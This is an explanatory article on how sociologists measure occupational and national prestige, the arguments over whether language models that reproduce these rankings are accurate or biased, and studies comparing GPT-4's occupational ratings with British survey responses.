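# Status hierarchies in language models and their effects on hiring and other decisions

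## How sociologists measure the status of occupations and nations

A status hierarchy ranks people, groups, occupations or countries by how much others respect them and how competent others assume they are. Most members of a society recognise its main hierarchies. They know that a surgeon ranks above a dishwasher, whether or not they think this is right. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that such people wrote, and some employers use these models to screen job applications. It therefore matters whether the models also learn the hierarchies, and how the hierarchies affect their output.

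A language model might be able to state which of two occupations most people look up to. It might also use that ranking to make predictions, such as guessing a stranger's income from a job title, or decisions, such as advancing the applicant with the more prestigious title. A model that can state the ranking does not necessarily use it to make decisions. Testing any of this requires a ranking measured without a model's help. Sociologists have produced such rankings of occupations since the 1940s, but they have nothing as good for nations.

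### Status, wealth and power

The German sociologist Max Weber divided social stratification into class, status and power. Accominotti (2024), in *Status Inequality and Status Hierarchies*, stresses that status exists only when others grant it, whereas people can seize wealth and power for themselves. Income and education are closely related to status but distinct from it. Fujishiro (2010), in a study of work and health, treats both as resources that imply status and occupational prestige as the explicit measure of it. Occupational prestige is the average standing that people give an occupation in a survey.

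The three differ in practice. In *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014), the American public rated lobbyists the same as bank tellers, and ministers of religion about the same as bankers.

### From a ladder of boxes to a score

Those ratings come from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults by NORC at the University of Chicago. In 2012, interviewers gave respondents cards with job titles and a board with nine boxes in a column, with box 1 marked as the bottom and box 9 as the top. Respondents put each card in the box that matched the occupation's "social standing". They could move cards later or set aside titles they did not know. Nearly a quarter of those given "skycap", an airport porter, did not rate it. Each of the 1,001 respondents received 90 titles, of which 20 were the same for everyone and 70 came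 from one of twelve separate sets, so the survey covered 860 titles in total.

Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, turned the boxes into scores. They first dropped people who seemed to have read the ladder upside down, who rated fewer than 20 titles, or who used so little of the ladder that their answers barely ranked anything. That left 82,800 ratings from 946 people. The standard score then stretches the average rating from a scale of 1 to 9 onto a scale of 0 to 100:

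Prestige = 12.5 × (average rating − 1)

Applying the formula to three of Smith and Son's averages, which they round to one decimal place, gives the following.

| Occupation | Average rating | Calculation | Prestige score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 7.6 | 12.5 × 6.6 | 82.5 |
| Accountant | 5.7 | 12.5 × 4.7 | 58.75 |
| Janitor | 3.0 | 12.5 × 2.0 | 25 |

An average score doesn't show how much raters disagree. Suppose four raters all put one job in box 5, while two of them put another job in box 1 and two put it in box 9. Both jobs score 50. Valentino's dissertation on the same 2012 data, *What is a 'Good' Job?* (2019), finds that raters disagree least about hair stylists and most about fashion models. An alternative, the threshold score, is the percentage of raters who choose box 5 or higher, which would be 100 for the first job in the example and 50 for the second. Hout and colleagues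 recommend it because standard scores bunch together. Nearly half of all occupations lie within ten points of the mean, and small differences in that range are not very informative.

Raters also differ in generosity. Hout and colleagues handle this with a model in which each rating is a sum of four parts:

Prestige<sub>ij</sub> = μ + α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, α<sub>i</sub> is the effect of occupation i, β<sub>j</sub> is how generously rater j tends to rate, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is the residual. The adjusted score leaves out β<sub>j</sub>. This correction changes threshold scores little overall (corrected and uncorrected scores correlate at 0.996), though a few occupations move by as much as ten percentage points.

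### Opinion scales and socioeconomic indices

A prestige score records people's opinions of an occupation. A socioeconomic index, which the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan introduced in 1961, is instead calculated from workers' education and earnings. Researchers fit an equation that predicts each occupation's prestige from these two measures, then use the prediction in place of the rating. In the simplest version that Hout and colleagues fitted, the index equals about 3, plus 0.433 times the percentage of workers with at least some college education, plus 0.440 times the percentage who earn $45,000 or more. An occupation where 80 percent of workers have at least some college education and 60 percent earn $45,000 or more would score about 64.

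Schooling and pay account for about 70 percent of the variation in prestige across occupations in these equations. The remainder is large enough to affect comparisons of a language model with either scale. A model that tracked only schooling and pay could closely match a socioeconomic index and still miss the other reasons people respect clergy or distrust lobbyists.

Sociologists comparing countries usually measure opinions of occupations with the Standard International Occupational Prestige Scale (SIOPS), which Donald Treiman built in 1977 from surveys in many countries. It gives each occupation a single score for use in every country. Treiman theorized that any complex division of labour gives some occupations more power than others, that power brings privilege, and that power and privilege together bring prestige, so occupations should rank in much the same order in every society. Later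 sociologists named this regularity the "Treiman constant".

### How far people agree

The constant describes average ratings, and individual raters agree much less. Of the 20 titles that everyone rated, Smith and Son took the three highest (banker, lawyer and head of a state government department) and the three lowest (janitor, telephone solicitor and private housekeeper). About 77 percent of respondents put the first three in the upper half of the ladder and the last three in the lower half. About 6 percent did the reverse, a few of them probably through recording errors, and the rest put all six in the same half. Valentino found that some people gave surgeons the lowest possible rating and some gave restaurant table clearers the highest. More than a quarter of raters placed teachers below the average of all the jobs they rated.

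Disagreement also varies by social group. Lynn, Shi and Kiley (2024), in *Intersectional Group Agreement on the Occupational Order*, grouped GSS respondents by race, sex and highest degree, and scored agreement within each group from 0 (what random placement would produce) to 1 (identical placements). No group scored much above 0.5, which corresponds to an average gap of about one and a half boxes per occupation. Highly educated white men and women agreed most, both among themselves and with each other. The other groups agreed less and did not share an alternative ranking. Valentino (2022), in *Status Lenses*, finds differences in the same direction for race, education and income taken separately. Women agree with one another about as much as men do once the other differences are held constant, but women and Black respondents place high- and low-status jobs further apart.

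One explanation, which Lynn and colleagues take from earlier work, is that educated people simply rate jobs as good if they require a degree and bad if they don't. The public's ranking is an average, and some people agree with it much more closely than others. If educated people also write more than their share of the text that models learn from, a model's ranking may be closer to theirs than to the average. We cannot tell from the surveys whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason to be careful when saying whose rankings a model matches.

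### What predicts a job's prestige

Required training and pay are the strongest predictors of an occupation's rating in every analysis. Valentino combined some 81,000 individual ratings with government data on each occupation and found that an occupation one standard deviation higher in required training is rated about 0.19 standard deviations higher. The same difference in pay predicts a rating 0.23 standard deviations higher.

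An occupation's prestige also depends, though less, on who holds the job. Valentino finds that, with training, pay and industry held constant, prestige follows a U-shaped curve, lowest for occupations that are about half female and rising toward both ends. The rise toward the female end is unexpected, since work that women do tends to pay less. Compared with an evenly mixed job, one with 15 percent women gains about as much prestige as an extra $14,000 in average pay would bring, and one with 85 percent women gains slightly more. Nurse practitioners, 93 percent of whom are women, averaged 6.6 on the ladder. Physician assistants, 67 percent of whom are women, averaged 6.0 for nearly the same pay, though the word "assistant" may account for part of that gap. Men and women each gave somewhat more credit to jobs held by their own gender, but both groups' ratings showed the curve.

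The higher the white share of an occupation's workforce, the higher its rating. An increase from 50 to 90 percent white is associated with about the same rise in rating as an extra $21,250 in average pay. Most of this pattern comes from white raters with college degrees and Asian raters. Black raters with a degree also rate whiter occupations higher, but white raters without a degree do so only slightly, and Black raters without a degree do not.

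Hout and colleagues, using the same survey, found no significant effect of the percentage of women or of Black workers. This conflicts less with Valentino's results than it seems to, because Hout and colleagues looked for straight-line effects in averages for 539 occupational categories, and a straight line fitted to a U-shaped pattern is nearly flat. Valentino's own straight-line estimate for gender was also tiny. For race, Valentino used the percentage of white workers, controlled for industry, and let the effect differ between groups of raters, some of which showed no effect. Neither analysis can establish cause, since occupations differ in many ways that are not recorded in government tables. The gender pattern also varies by country. Krueger (2026) finds the U shape in Germans' ratings of their own jobs and cites other German and Spanish studies with the same shape, but also cites a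 Swedish study and an earlier Spanish one in which gender-mixed occupations ranked highest.

### Scores that age

Researchers in Spain built comparable scales of occupational status in 1991 and 2013, which allows a direct test of whether the ranking is stable. In *Is the "Treiman constant" actually constant?*, Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga converted both scales to one classification and compared the ranks. The rank correlation was 0.734 across 66 broad groups of occupations and 0.556 across 207 narrower groups, where 1 would mean an identical order. Professionals mostly stayed near the top and unskilled workers near the bottom. Managers, politicians and clerks fell in the ranking, while carers, nurses, firefighters and some semi-skilled manual workers rose.

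Some of this change may reflect the public mood at the time of the second survey, when Spanish unemployment stood at 26 percent and many people blamed politicians, business leaders and bankers for it. Changes in pay are unlikely to explain it, because Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga found that the ranking of occupations by wages had stayed stable. In the American data, education was a stronger predictor of prestige than pay in the 1960s and in 1989, but by 2012 the two were about equally strong. Hout and colleagues could not tell whether opinion had shifted or only the census categories had changed.

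SIOPS scores do not automatically reflect such movements. Krueger points out that the German scores still rest mainly on surveys from the 1950s through the 1970s, which later researchers recoded to fit newer job classifications without surveying the public again. This complicates any comparison with a language model, because a model that ranks nurses above their SIOPS position may be mistaken or may have learned from text written after Treiman's respondents were surveyed.

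### Nations have no ladder

No measure of national status is as widely accepted as SIOPS is for occupations. Researchers testing whether a model ranks countries as people do must choose among substitutes, each of which measures something different.

National income per head is the easiest measure to obtain. It measures average output or earnings, and therefore wealth, which Weber distinguished from status. A small oil exporter can rank near the top on income but be less well regarded than a poorer country with famous universities. Total national income produces a different ranking because it tends to be higher in countries with large populations, and it is closer to a measure of power.

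Country-reputation surveys are closer to prestige ratings. Polling firms ask people in several countries what they think of other countries' governments, products, culture and inhabitants, and combine the answers into an index. The index reflects how outsiders see a country, and it depends on whom the firm polls and how it weights the parts. Admiration for a country's food and beaches can raise its score, though it isn't evidence of how competent the country's engineers are.

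Social-distance surveys measure attitudes towards people, so they come closest to what happens when an employer reads an applicant's nationality. The sociologist Emory Bogardus devised the classic version in the 1920s. Respondents state how close a relationship they would accept with members of a given national or ethnic group, on a scale from marriage into the family, through friend, neighbour and workmate, to exclusion from the country. The scale measures acceptance rather than perceived competence, so respondents can think a group highly competent but not want its members as neighbours, or welcome them as neighbours but doubt their skills.

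A finding that a model "ranks countries by status" therefore depends heavily on the measure of status used. A ranking that matches national income could mean only that the model has learned which countries are rich.

### From a ranking to a judgement about a person

Expectation states theory is the main sociological account of how people go from knowing that surgeons outrank janitors in their society to assuming that a particular surgeon has better ideas than a particular janitor about, say, the hospital car park. Joseph Berger and colleagues developed the theory to explain why groups of supposed equals so quickly acquire leaders and followers, and why the leaders tend to be those with higher standing outside the group.

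When a committee on that car park includes one surgeon and one janitor, the other members notice the difference in job title. The theory calls job title a status characteristic, an attribute from which people infer competence even when it has no bearing on the task. Unless something shows the members that the difference is irrelevant, they expect better suggestions from the surgeon. They then ask the surgeon first, listen longer and give way more readily. The surgeon's proposals prevail, which seems to confirm the expectation, even though the janitor may know something useful from being the only member who sees the car park at six in the morning.

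Berger's experimental test uses two people and a task with no obvious answer, according to *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a thesis that adapts the design to language models. Each participant makes a choice, learns the partner's choice and then decides again. The researcher counts how often people keep their first answer and how often they defer. Participants know their partner's status but not their partner's ability, so a difference in how often they defer shows the effect of status.

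Ridgeway (2014) argues in *Why Status Matters for Inequality* that shared status beliefs bias judgements of competence and fitness for authority in workplaces and schools, and that the resulting small advantages add up until they steer members of higher-status groups into positions with money and power. People can act on such a belief without personally endorsing it, simply because they think everyone else holds it. The Spanish surveys measured what people think others believe by asking respondents how society values each occupation. It is unclear from the GSS wording whether respondents reported their own view or what they took to be the general one.

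### How a language model could acquire a ranking

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. The model can learn much of the prestige ranking of occupations this way without being given a table of ratings, because people's writing habits reflect it. Writers say that someone was "only" a janitor and "rose" to become a judge, they quote a physician's opinion with the title attached, and they explain why a lawyer gave up the law to drive a bus but seldom feel the need to explain the opposite move. Learning these habits helps the model predict the next word. OpenAI's GPT-4 fits this account, since its ratings of occupations agree with prestige surveys. A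 model could learn a ranking of countries in the same way, though text about countries mixes wealth, fame, fear and affection in proportions that no survey has established.

In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that human or automated graders prefer. This can change how the model expresses a ranking without erasing it. For example, a model may politely refuse to say which country has the cleverest people while its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, still contain a ranking of countries. Researchers say that a model encodes such information when they can recover it from the model's answers or activations, whether or not it affects a decision. Post-training can also reinforce common status beliefs if the graders share them and prefer answers that defer to a professor. A model that has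 learned to refuse direct questions about rank may still use rank when it scores a résumé, even when nobody has asked about rank.

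## Three views: accurate description, harmful bias, or a matter of use

People who agree that a language model has learned a status hierarchy may disagree about whether that is a problem. Some regard the ranking as a correct description of society, no more objectionable than a correct population figure. Others consider it a harmful bias even when it correctly reflects what most people believe. Still others think the ranking can do harm only when someone uses it to make decisions about people.

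### The case for accurate description

The defence of a model that ranks surgeons above janitors has four premises:

1. Status hierarchies are social facts. Someone can be right or wrong about how much the British respect nurses, just as about how many nurses Britain has.
2. A model needs these facts to interpret and write ordinary text, so a model that lacked them would be a worse model.
3. Researchers can compare a model's ranking with surveys of people. Where the two agree, the model's ranking is accurate.
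4. Describing a ranking does not amount to approving of it.

If the premises hold, a model that reproduces the public's ranking is working as it should, and a critic who calls the ranking biased is objecting to the public's views rather than the model.

Even sociologists who want to reduce status inequality support the first premise. Ridgeway cites research on American stereotypes in which virtually everyone, including members of low-ranking groups, knows what status beliefs "most people" hold. In *The Significance of Status* (2022), Ridgeway and Markus call status "apparently universal in human societies".

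Everyday examples make the second premise plausible. A reader who did not know that some occupations have higher status than others would not understand why a barrister's parents in a novel object to her marrying a bus driver, or why a newspaper reported that a qualified surgeon was driving a taxi. A translator working into Korean has to know who outranks whom to choose the right verb endings.

Some researchers trust the third premise enough to use models as measuring instruments. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, de Vries, Hill and Ruis prompted commercial models to build four scales, each covering a different facet of prestige, and validated them against scales based on human ratings. They conclude that the method can produce valid measures, "though with some important limitations". They start from the observation that models trained on much of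 the internet reflect society's biases and stereotypes. The method depends on this property, which critics object to.

In a companion paper, *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?*, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the social status of common occupations and then justify the ratings. GPT-4o cited pay, training, social value and authority over others, all of which sociologists had already identified. It also cited how visible or famous an occupation makes people, which earlier research had largely overlooked. A useful instrument might be expected both to reproduce known results and to suggest something new to check. The justifications are better evidence of how people write about prestige than of how GPT-4o arrived at its numbers, since a model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its answer.

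In *A Technological Construction of Society*, an International Labour Organization working paper, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of 580 occupations and other roles with those of 2,429 British residents. The two rankings were similar enough that they credited GPT-4 with "strong sociological competence". They suggest that researchers run an "algorithmic pre-survey" on a model to find which questions deserve a closer look before paying human respondents. They do not think a model can replace those respondents, least of all those from minorities.

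Psychologists who study stereotypes offer a more general defence. In *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) define a stereotype as any belief about a group and its members, true or false, and stereotype accuracy as how well such beliefs match what the group is like. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing people's beliefs with an independent criterion, such as census figures. Jussim and colleagues complain that social scientists called stereotypes inaccurate for about 70 years before seriously trying to check.

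Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, call stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. They also argue that stereotypes cannot all be false, because then it would be false that two groups differ and also false that they do not. They count an average belief as accurate if it falls within 10 percent of the measured value, or within a quarter of a standard deviation. For example, if people thought on average that 52 percent of a group had finished college and the census gave 55 percent, the belief would count as accurate. When researchers instead correlate beliefs with measured values, the threshold is 0.40, and nearly all the correlations for widely shared beliefs about race and gender exceed 0.50. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in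 magnitude*, reports on a newer study by the psychologist Alice Eagly and a co-author, in which people correctly guessed whether men or women score higher on a trait about 85 percent of the time.

Beliefs about nations do much worse on tests of accuracy. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein found that stereotypes of national character (that one nation is more conscientious than another, say) correlated at around zero with the nations' scores on personality questionnaires. One study that compared the stereotypes with people's behaviour found high accuracy, and nobody has explained the discrepancy well. Stereotype accuracy is therefore a weaker defence of a model's beliefs about nationalities than of its beliefs about men and women.

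Jussim and colleagues also limit what anyone can call accurate. "Most Dutch people support legal marijuana" is a description, and a survey can confirm or refute it. "I don't like the Dutch" and "girls should wear pink" are not descriptions, so no evidence could show them to be accurate or inaccurate. Three statements about status that are easy to run together come apart when this test is applied:

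| Statement | What could show it to be accurate |
| --- | --- |
| Most people respect surgeons more than janitors | A prestige survey |
| Surgeons are better than janitors at planning a car park | A test of car-park planning |
| Surgeons deserve more respect than janitors | Nothing, since it is a judgement of value |

The case for accurate description applies to a model that outputs the first statement. Using that statement as evidence for the second requires further support, which a prestige survey cannot provide.

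### The case for harm

A critic can accept that a model's ranking matches the public's and object to it anyway, on these grounds:

1. Status beliefs help to produce the inequality that they appear to describe.
2. The rankings already contain judgements about gender, race and national origin.
3. A model repeats the rankings to millions of users, in a tone that sounds neutral.
4. What people hear about status affects what they believe and choose, so the repetition helps to preserve the rankings.
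5. Portraying a group as less worthy or less able harms its members even if nobody loses a job over it.

Accuracy is then no defence, because an accurate copy of a harmful belief still helps to spread it.

Ridgeway's work is the main support for the first premise. In experiments on how status beliefs form, researchers gave one type of person control of more of a group's resources. This control made them look masterful, and participants soon concluded that this type of person was more capable. People of the disadvantaged type came to believe this too. Once the belief forms, it has effects regardless of who holds the resources. In Ridgeway's example, a man and a woman lead from the same position with the same resources, but the man has more influence because others see him as slightly better at the job.

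The belief also changes how people behave, as it did on the car-park committee. Ridgeway cites evidence that it even leads otherwise equal people to perform differently on a task. This makes it harder to measure whether a stereotype is accurate, because a researcher who compared the belief with the two groups' performance would find it accurate even though the belief had helped create the difference. Where people believe that society rewards merit, the difference also makes those with good jobs seem to have earned them through superior ability, which discourages people from questioning the hierarchy.

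The second premise concerns what the rankings contain. Valentino's analysis of American ratings found that occupations with a larger share of white workers receive higher ratings than their pay and training predict, and a model that copies the ratings also copies that pattern. Gmyrek and colleagues found that GPT-4's prestige ratings fitted those of white respondents over 25 best, and those of non-white men of every age and non-white women of 55 and over worst. Compared with white women of the same age, non-white men of 55 and over tended to rate professional and managerial jobs lower, and service jobs and machine work higher. Only a fifth of these men were born in the United Kingdom, and Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that they may think better of the jobs that are open to newcomers. Critics of the accurate-description view can therefore reply that a model describes some people's opinions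 more accurately than others'.

#### The feedback argument

The third and fourth premises together make up the feedback argument, which Gmyrek and colleagues put forward as a warning. By the time they wrote, GPT-4's users already numbered more than 100 million, and they feared that it could become an "amplifier" of opinions about occupations. The process would run as follows:

1. A model learns something close to the majority's opinion of each occupation.
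2. Users ask it which career to choose, or employers build it into software for recruitment and performance reviews.
3. Some users move their opinions and choices towards the majority's.
4. Later writing, some of it by models, expresses the majority's opinion more often, and new models learn from that writing.

Gmyrek and colleagues describe the first three steps, and the fourth would complete the loop. In their example, a young person asks for career advice and gets an over-optimistic picture of an occupation because the model has missed the stigma attached to it. Members of minorities might get advice that reflects an average opinion they do not share. The researchers also put the same question to GPT-4 fifty times, and its ratings varied much less than those of different people did. A school-leaver who asks several people about plumbing will hear different opinions and can discount a snobbish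 one, but one who asks a chatbot several times will probably hear much the same opinion each time.

Gmyrek and colleagues did not measure whether using GPT-4 changed anyone's opinion, so the argument rests partly on evidence about how stereotypes pass between people. *Many mickles make a muckle* (2025) reports four experiments on whether gender stereotypes re-emerge by themselves through cultural evolution, the gradual change in information as people pass it on. The first provided some evidence that they do. The effect was stronger when the people described appeared in a stereotypically feminine or masculine occupation, and weaker when they were all of one gender. The researchers conclude that a bias in memory, if enough people share it, might be enough to keep a stereotype going, even if no one wants it to survive.

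Jussim, one of the accuracy researchers, agrees in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017) that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but concludes that on average they are "weak, fragile, and fleeting". On this evidence, a slightly distorted expectation usually fades when people meet the person it concerns. Both positions can be right, because Ridgeway argues that small advantages add up, so no single effect has to be large. Neither group of researchers set out to answer whether the effects add up in encounters with a chatbot.

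#### Two kinds of harm

Critics who say that a model is biased may be referring to quite different harms. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems and sorted them using an existing distinction between allocational and representational harm. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly between social groups. It causes representational harm when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

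Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About one in six blurred the two kinds of harm, naming an immediate representational harm such as stereotyping alongside a more distant allocational one. Many of these justified the work by speculating about how stereotypes might later affect résumé filtering, without measuring the effect. The papers also used "racial bias" to mean several different things. In one paper it meant that a system placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In others it meant that a filter scored tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets.

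Blodgett and colleagues argue that calling a system biased is always a moral judgement, because it classes some behaviour as good and some as harmful. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, whom it harms, how and why. A critic of prestige rankings must do this too, because a high correlation with SIOPS is not enough to establish bias.

They do think that representational harm is serious even when it doesn't cost anyone a job. Their main example is the offensiveness filter. It can get tweets removed, a practical loss for the people who wrote them, but it also repeats the old judgement that African-American English is bad English and that its speakers are inadequate. By the same reasoning, a model that habitually describes caretakers as people who failed to become something better would wrong caretakers even if no employer ever read the text. Blodgett and colleagues add that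 some behaviours may be harmful because they maintain social hierarchies. On this account, faithfully reproducing a hierarchy may itself cause harm, whereas a defender of accurate description counts it as a success.

### The case for judging the use

Suppose a sociology student asks a model which of ten occupations the British respect most, and the model gives the order that a survey would give. A recruiter then asks the same model to pick five of ten applicants for a job as a warehouse supervisor. One applicant used to be a bank clerk and another a cleaner, and the model prefers the clerk because clerks rank higher. The model has drawn on the same knowledge both times. Many people would find nothing wrong with the first answer and a good deal wrong with the second. The argument for judging each use separately generalises from such pairs:

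1. The same knowledge of status serves many purposes, some of them harmless and some useful.
2. A model can encode a ranking without acting on it.
3. A true statement about a group does not by itself entitle anyone to treat a member of the group in a particular way.
4. When an irrelevant sign of status costs an applicant a place on a shortlist, the wrong lies in the decision.

The decision is therefore what should be judged, and a developer who erased the model's knowledge of status would be addressing the wrong problem. Erasing it could also do harm, because a model that could not recognise status could not warn an employer that a job advertisement was snobbish or help an auditor look for prejudice in a firm's past hiring.

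Gmyrek and colleagues partly support this position in their policy advice. They welcome models as research tools but want clear rules for their use at work. They suggest banning some practices outright, especially the surveillance of workers and the predictive profiling of individuals, and recommend that employers consult workers before introducing such systems. Their support is only partial because they would also require developers to reduce biases in training data and publish regular audits.

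Fuentes and Mueller (2026) provide technical evidence for the second premise in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, which measures a model's internal estimate of its user's expertise. They recorded a model's activations as it processed statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices, and subtracted the novices' average from the experts' to get a direction that corresponds to expertise. They then asked three small open models questions about work, adding a clause such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Hispanic", and measured how far the activations pointed in that direction. Changing the race or gender in the clause often shifted this internal measure while barely changing how complex the model's answer was.

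Fuentes and Mueller count it as bias when gender, race or socioeconomic status affects a model's internal estimate of someone's competence, whether or not the output changes, so they would reject the conclusion that only decisions matter. They reason that an association with no effect on one task might affect another, because artificially strengthening or weakening the expertise direction changed the models' hiring decisions. Someone who judges by use can agree that this is a reason to test more kinds of decision and still deny that an unused association wrongs anybody.

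Research on human psychology supports the third premise. In a well-known riddle, a car crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, he's my son." Many people struggle to see that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The belief that surgeons are usually men is accurate, but it makes the answer harder to see. Morehouse's thesis, *Stereotypes that Dumbfound*, examines this belief in seven experiments with more than 7,000 participants and shows how a stereotype that is accurate for a group can impede accurate inference about an individual. A supplementary chapter covers tests for the same failure in GPT-4.

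The third premise also covers cases in which the group statistic would improve a prediction. Jussim and colleagues borrow the term "forbidden base rate" from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors. It means a statistic that belongs in a probability calculation but whose use offends a moral, religious or political community. Jussim and colleagues raise it as an example of the social pressure that keeps scientists from asking certain questions. Someone who judges by use can agree that scientists should be free to study such statistics and still want to keep them out of certain decisions. For instance, a bank might know that default rates differ between ethnic groups, and the law can forbid it to use that difference in loan decisions.

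This position depends on distinguishing between answering a question and making a decision, and the career advice that worries Gmyrek and colleagues is hard to classify. If a model steers a school-leaver away from plumbing, the school-leaver still makes the decision, but possibly because of a status belief that the model presented as information. People who judge only the use can count advice as a use, but they then have to explain why the answer to the sociology question is not also a use, since the same school-leaver might read it.

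### Where the views part

The views differ partly because they rest on different facts. The case for accurate description depends on whether models' rankings match human ones. If a model ranks occupations or countries in an order that no public recognises, it cannot be describing public opinion, and critics can object that it is inaccurate as well as harmful. Even a match would not show whose opinion the model reflects, and for countries there is no agreed ranking to compare it with.

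Whether the rankings affect decisions matters most to those who judge them by use. They have no objection to a model that can reproduce the prestige order perfectly but advances the same applicants whatever their former job titles. Their critics could still cite representational harm and the feedback argument.

It also matters whether status predicts anything relevant to the decision. A prestige survey shows that people respect bank clerks more than cleaners, but not that former bank clerks make better warehouse supervisors than former cleaners with otherwise similar résumés. If status predicts nothing beyond what the rest of the résumé does, a model that relies on it is making a mistake, and people with any of the three views can agree on that.

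If status does predict performance to some degree, however, an employer might defend the model's preference as statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the average of a group because information about the individual is incomplete. One reply, based on Ridgeway's account, is that the clerk may have become the better candidate partly because earlier employers also believed clerks were better and gave them more chances to learn. Researchers can measure how well status predicts performance, and perhaps how much of the difference earlier treatment caused. Whether an employer may then hold the difference against a particular cleaner is a moral question, and people who hold the three views would still disagree about it even if they agreed on every measurement.

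## Do models reproduce the prestige order of occupations?

A language model can closely reproduce the public's ranking of occupations when asked to predict it. In the most thorough comparison so far, GPT-4's average prestige ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of British raters. There is less evidence on how models rank occupations when they aren't asked to predict the public's ranking, and it mostly suggests a weaker version of the human order.

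### The ranking in word statistics

Researchers found traces of the occupational hierarchy in text before chatbots were widely used. *The presence of occupational structure in online texts* (Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas, 2020) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In embeddings computed from a huge archive of web pages, "doctor" scored 0.61 with "cardiologist" and 0.25 with "barmaid". "Theatre" scored 0.21 with "senator" and 0.12 with "typist", while "bowling" scored 0.05 with "senator" and 0.16 with "typist".

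Kmetty and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair among 204 occupations, then used factor analysis to summarise these similarities with a few underlying dimensions. The procedure had no information about which occupations stood higher. In the three-dimension version, the first dimension had chairpersons, professors and chancellors near one end and waiters, plumbers and bricklayers near the other. This dimension correlated at 0.71 with the International Socio-Economic Index (ISEI), and the two put about 75 percent of occupation pairs in the same order. Embeddings from news and encyclopedia text produced nearly the same dimension, and a variant that also used parts of words raised the correlation with ISEI to 0.78.

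ISEI is a socioeconomic index, so these figures don't show how well the embeddings match public esteem. The embeddings also rank doctors, dentists, pharmacists and solicitors much too low. Kmetty and colleagues suggest that the health professions rank low because they appear in text near unpleasant words about illness, and because people of every class visit a doctor, which links the word to all levels of society. Pay never emerged as a separate dimension, even when they allowed five. Gender emerged as the fourth, with receptionists, waitresses and babysitters at one end. The text therefore contained a rough social order, but it was mixed with subject matter, and the researchers had no way to measure prestige alone.

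### GPT-4 and the British public

GPT-4 answered when Gmyrek and colleagues asked it to rate the prestige of 576 occupations and four other roles, such as student and homemaker. They had first checked that British people understood the titles. In March 2022, 1,219 people rated the prestige of occupations with a slider from 0 to 100, and another 1,210 rated their social value. The researchers left both terms undefined to avoid influencing the answers. Each person rated about 245 titles.

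The researchers gave GPT-4 one title at a time and told it to answer a British survey in a way "representative of an UK average resident". They ran the full list 50 times and averaged the scores for each title. GPT-4's five most prestigious occupations were cardiologist, judge, psychiatrist, robotics engineer and general practitioner, three of which were also in the British top five. It consistently gave almost every illegal occupation zero, while the British average for a pimp was 7.7.

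Gmyrek and colleagues compared the two orders by converting each set of averages to standard scores, the number of standard deviations an occupation is above or below the mean of its set. The two sets were highly correlated for most types of work.

| Occupations | Correlation for prestige | Correlation for social value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 580 titles | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Professionals | 0.92 | 0.90 |
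| Technicians and associate professionals | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Service and sales workers | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Clerical support workers | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Clerical work is the clear exception, perhaps partly because clerical jobs have similar prestige and are therefore harder to rank. The illegal occupations probably raise the overall figure, since jobs such as human trafficker are easy to place at the bottom. The 0.92 among professionals is more impressive because that group contains no such easy cases.

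GPT-4 gave higher scores on average than the British raters did, a difference that correlations don't measure. Its mean score was 54.1 for prestige, against the raters' 45.9, and 63.5 for social value, against their 48.9. A sociologist who only wants the order of occupations can easily correct for this, but a school-leaver who asks the model how much respect an occupation gets out of 100 will get an inflated number.

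The standard deviation of GPT-4's prestige scores for any one job title across the 50 runs was at most 8.9 points and sometimes zero, because it kept returning the same few numbers. This small spread is partly to be expected, since GPT-4 was answering for one average person each time, not for 50 different respondents. The runs therefore don't show how much British people disagree about an occupation. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models' answers about well-being also vary much less than people's, but largely keep the same relation to socioeconomic position.

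### How much error a correlation of 0.92 allows

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in British ratings that GPT-4's ratings account for:

0.92² ≈ 0.85

About 15 percent remains unexplained. The square root of that remainder is the typical error, in standard deviations, of someone who uses GPT-4's scores to predict the British ones as well as a straight line allows:

√(1 − 0.92²) ≈ 0.39

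Errors of this size matter little when comparing surgeons with cleaners, but they can easily reverse the order of two occupations from the middle of the scale. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.92 would mean that about 87 percent of occupation pairs were in the same order in both. The same calculation for a correlation of 0.71 gives 75 percent, which is the share Kmetty and colleagues counted for word embeddings. For clerical jobs, where the correlation was 0.68, it gives about 74 percent, so GPT-4 ordered clerical jobs about as well as the embeddings ordered all occupations.

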